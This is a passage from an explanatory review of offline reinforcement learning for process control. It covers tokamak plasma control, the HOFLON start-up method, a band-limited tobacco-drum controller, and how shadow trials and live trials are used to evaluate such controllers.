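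The advisory arrangement could also have provided evidence about operators' preferences. An operator who rejects a recommendation meant to raise efficiency may be protecting something the reward omits, so a record of rejections and the reasons for them would be valuable.

### A fusion machine, and too much caution

DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas called plasma. Sonker and colleagues wanted to control how fast the plasma rotates at 33 positions between its centre and its edge. They had roughly four seconds of data from each of about 18,000 experiments. The reward was the negative squared distance from the target rotation speeds.

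Sonker and colleagues trained 25 dynamics models on the records and used them to compare 12 reinforcement learning methods with software that copied past actions. Only three of the 12 tracked the targets better than the copying software, which had an average error of 36.5. The best method had an error of 29.5, while conservative Q-learning had one of 80.8. They attribute the weak results to a small dataset, a complex task and penalties that made policies too cautious.

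Chan and colleagues had the opposite problem on their simulated reactor, where most start-ups failed without an uncertainty penalty. The winning policy on the tokamak task had no explicit penalty, but it trained on all 25 models in turn, so it couldn't rely on the errors of any single one. The comparison favored this policy, because it was tested on the same models it was trained on.

The researchers then ran this policy on the real machine and described the results as promising. The training data contained rotation profiles reconstructed after each experiment, but the live policy had to use rougher real-time estimates, so the researchers added random noise during training to prepare it. A plant historian that stores corrected or smoothed measurements could create the same mismatch between training and live data.

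*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a benchmark built from the same machine's records, gives some support for using dynamics models. Methods that used one did best on average for most objectives, though no method was best on every task.

### How HOFLON works

*HOFLON* deals with start-ups and changes of product, which experienced operators still often handle by hand. Many of those operators are retiring, and the aim is to learn from past runs without building a physical model of the plant. The method has two offline steps and two that repeat while the plant runs:

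1. For every recorded step, add up the discounted rewards from there to the end of the run. Train a value estimate, Q̂, to predict this total from the state and the action.
2. Train a neural network to compress each recorded state and action into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Unfamiliar combinations tend to reconstruct badly, so the reconstruction error φ measures distance from the region that past runs covered.
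3. At each control interval, read the current state and search for the action with the best combination of high value, familiarity and a small change from the last action.
4. Apply that action, wait for the next interval and search again.

The search in step 3 maximises

$$\hat{Q}(s_k,a) - \lambda_1\,\varphi(s_k,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a-a_{k-1}\rVert^2,$$

where s_k is the current state, a_{k−1} is the previous action, and the λs set the strength of the two penalties. Q̂ predicts what would follow if the controller took action a once and the historical controllers then took over again. By repeating this choice at every interval, HOFLON can combine good moves from different runs and do better than any one of them.

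Both test plants and their "historical" records were simulated. The records came from automatic controllers with randomly varied settings, not from operators. The first task was to start up a polymerisation reactor, raising the polymer concentration from zero to 100 kg per cubic metre while holding the temperature near 350 K. Over 100 start-ups, HOFLON averaged a total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the historical controllers. Implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that learns only from actions in the log, averaged 10,583.

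The second task was to switch a paper machine from one grade of paper to another. The paper's weight had to rise from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and its ash content from 7% to 17%, with moisture steady at 9%. The study reports the same total rewards for this task as for the reactor, which looks like a copying error, so the tracking errors are a better measure of performance.

| Average tracking error | Historical controllers | Implicit Q-learning | HOFLON |
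|---|---|---|---|
| Paper weight | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Ash content | 0.378 | 0.380 | 0.338 |
| Moisture | 0.253 | 0.300 | 0.194 |

HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better but paper weight worse. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz say that this follows from the weights they chose and that a mill could shift the balance. Simulation can't show whether a mill would accept the extra error in paper weight, because that depends on what its operators and managers want.

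Chan and colleagues later found that the familiarity penalty could affect the choice only between actions whose predicted values were almost equal. At a typical moment in a start-up, the predicted values of the possible actions differed by up to 247, while the penalties differed by at most 0.024. Near-ties were common because HOFLON's value estimate has many flat stretches. Removing the penalty made 4 of 15 start-ups fail, though none had failed with it.

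When they replaced this value estimate with a smoother one and used no uncertainty penalty, the failures were much worse. Coolant temperatures in the log had stayed between 340 and 345 K, but in the failed runs the controller raised the coolant to its maximum of 400 K, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. A large enough penalty prevented this. However, every run started from the same state, and only the measurement noise and the fitted value estimates varied.

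### A band around past actions

HOFLON discourages unfamiliar actions, whereas Wu and colleagues forbid them. Their controller is for a rotating drum that moistens and warms tobacco leaves with steam and water. It looks up similar past states in the log and averages the actions taken in them, giving more weight to the closest matches. The next action must then lie within a band around that average, u_ref. The band extends on each side by

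$$\Delta u = \max\big((\alpha+\beta\,c)\,|u_{\text{ref}}|,\; \delta\big),$$

where c is the controller's confidence in its dynamics model, α and β set the width, and δ is a minimum. As new data make the model more certain, the band widens.

A band is easy to explain to operators, but it can preserve their habits. Suppose the feed setting on the invented reactor rises in proportion to output, so that high feed is 20% above low feed. A 10% band around the usual setting would rule out high feed even if the new catalyst made it clearly better.

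The test used 16 logged batches in "advisor mode". At each step, the controller read the real state from the log and proposed an action, and its own model predicted the next state. The following step started again from the logged state. The predicted moisture and temperature were closer to their targets than the values the operators had achieved.

This is weak evidence. Each prediction covered only one step, so errors couldn't build up, and the same model was used to choose each action and to evaluate its result. Predictions also leave out much of the random variation in real measurements, so they look steadier than real measurements even if the control is no better. The optimiser also appears to have been able to adjust the moisture of the incoming tobacco, which operators can't set.

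For simplicity, the researchers centred the band on the operators' action at that moment in the batch, with a margin of about 10%. The test therefore didn't check the method's main idea, the search for similar past states. A live controller couldn't set the band this way, because it can't know what the operators are about to do.

### When does a check become a new trial?

Testing on held-out logs doesn't affect the plant as long as nobody acts on the results, but it can miss serious faults. Chan and colleagues compared two versions of their smoother value estimate that predicted held-out runs almost equally well. With a small uncertainty penalty, one version settled the simulated reactor within the logged conditions, while the other typically kept it outside them.

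Off-policy evaluation might reveal more, but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* calls it underexplored in this field. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz suggest another option, shadow trials, which record the software's proposed moves while the existing control system continues to run the plant. Engineers could then look for strange or unsafe proposals, though there is no agreed threshold for what counts as too strange.

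A shadow trial can't show the effects of the proposed moves. If the software kept recommending high feed on the invented reactor while the operators stayed at low feed, engineers would never see the temperature climb to 195 °C.

A new trial begins with the first action that wouldn't otherwise have been taken at the plant. At the power stations, this happened when an operator first changed a setting because of a recommendation. Operators can refuse advice that looks dangerous, which is a safeguard, but following a recommendation still produces a new trajectory. In the data centre, the trial began when the software took control of the first four units, and on the tokamak, it began when the policy first controlled a plasma.

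In some projects, the software continues learning after that point. The same survey describes work on an industrial distillation column in which software learned first from historical records, including records of manual operation, and then from the running process. The power-station and data-centre teams both designed their systems to be retrained on new records every few months. Those records would include the software's choices, so anyone using them to infer what operators want would have to separate those choices from the operators' choices.

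None of these studies took all three steps of asking operators to compare stretches of a plant log, training a policy on the reward learned from those comparisons, and testing that policy on a plant under changed conditions. The data-centre team had a log, a live test and changing server loads, but the site engineers advised on temperature limits and did not judge which periods had gone better.
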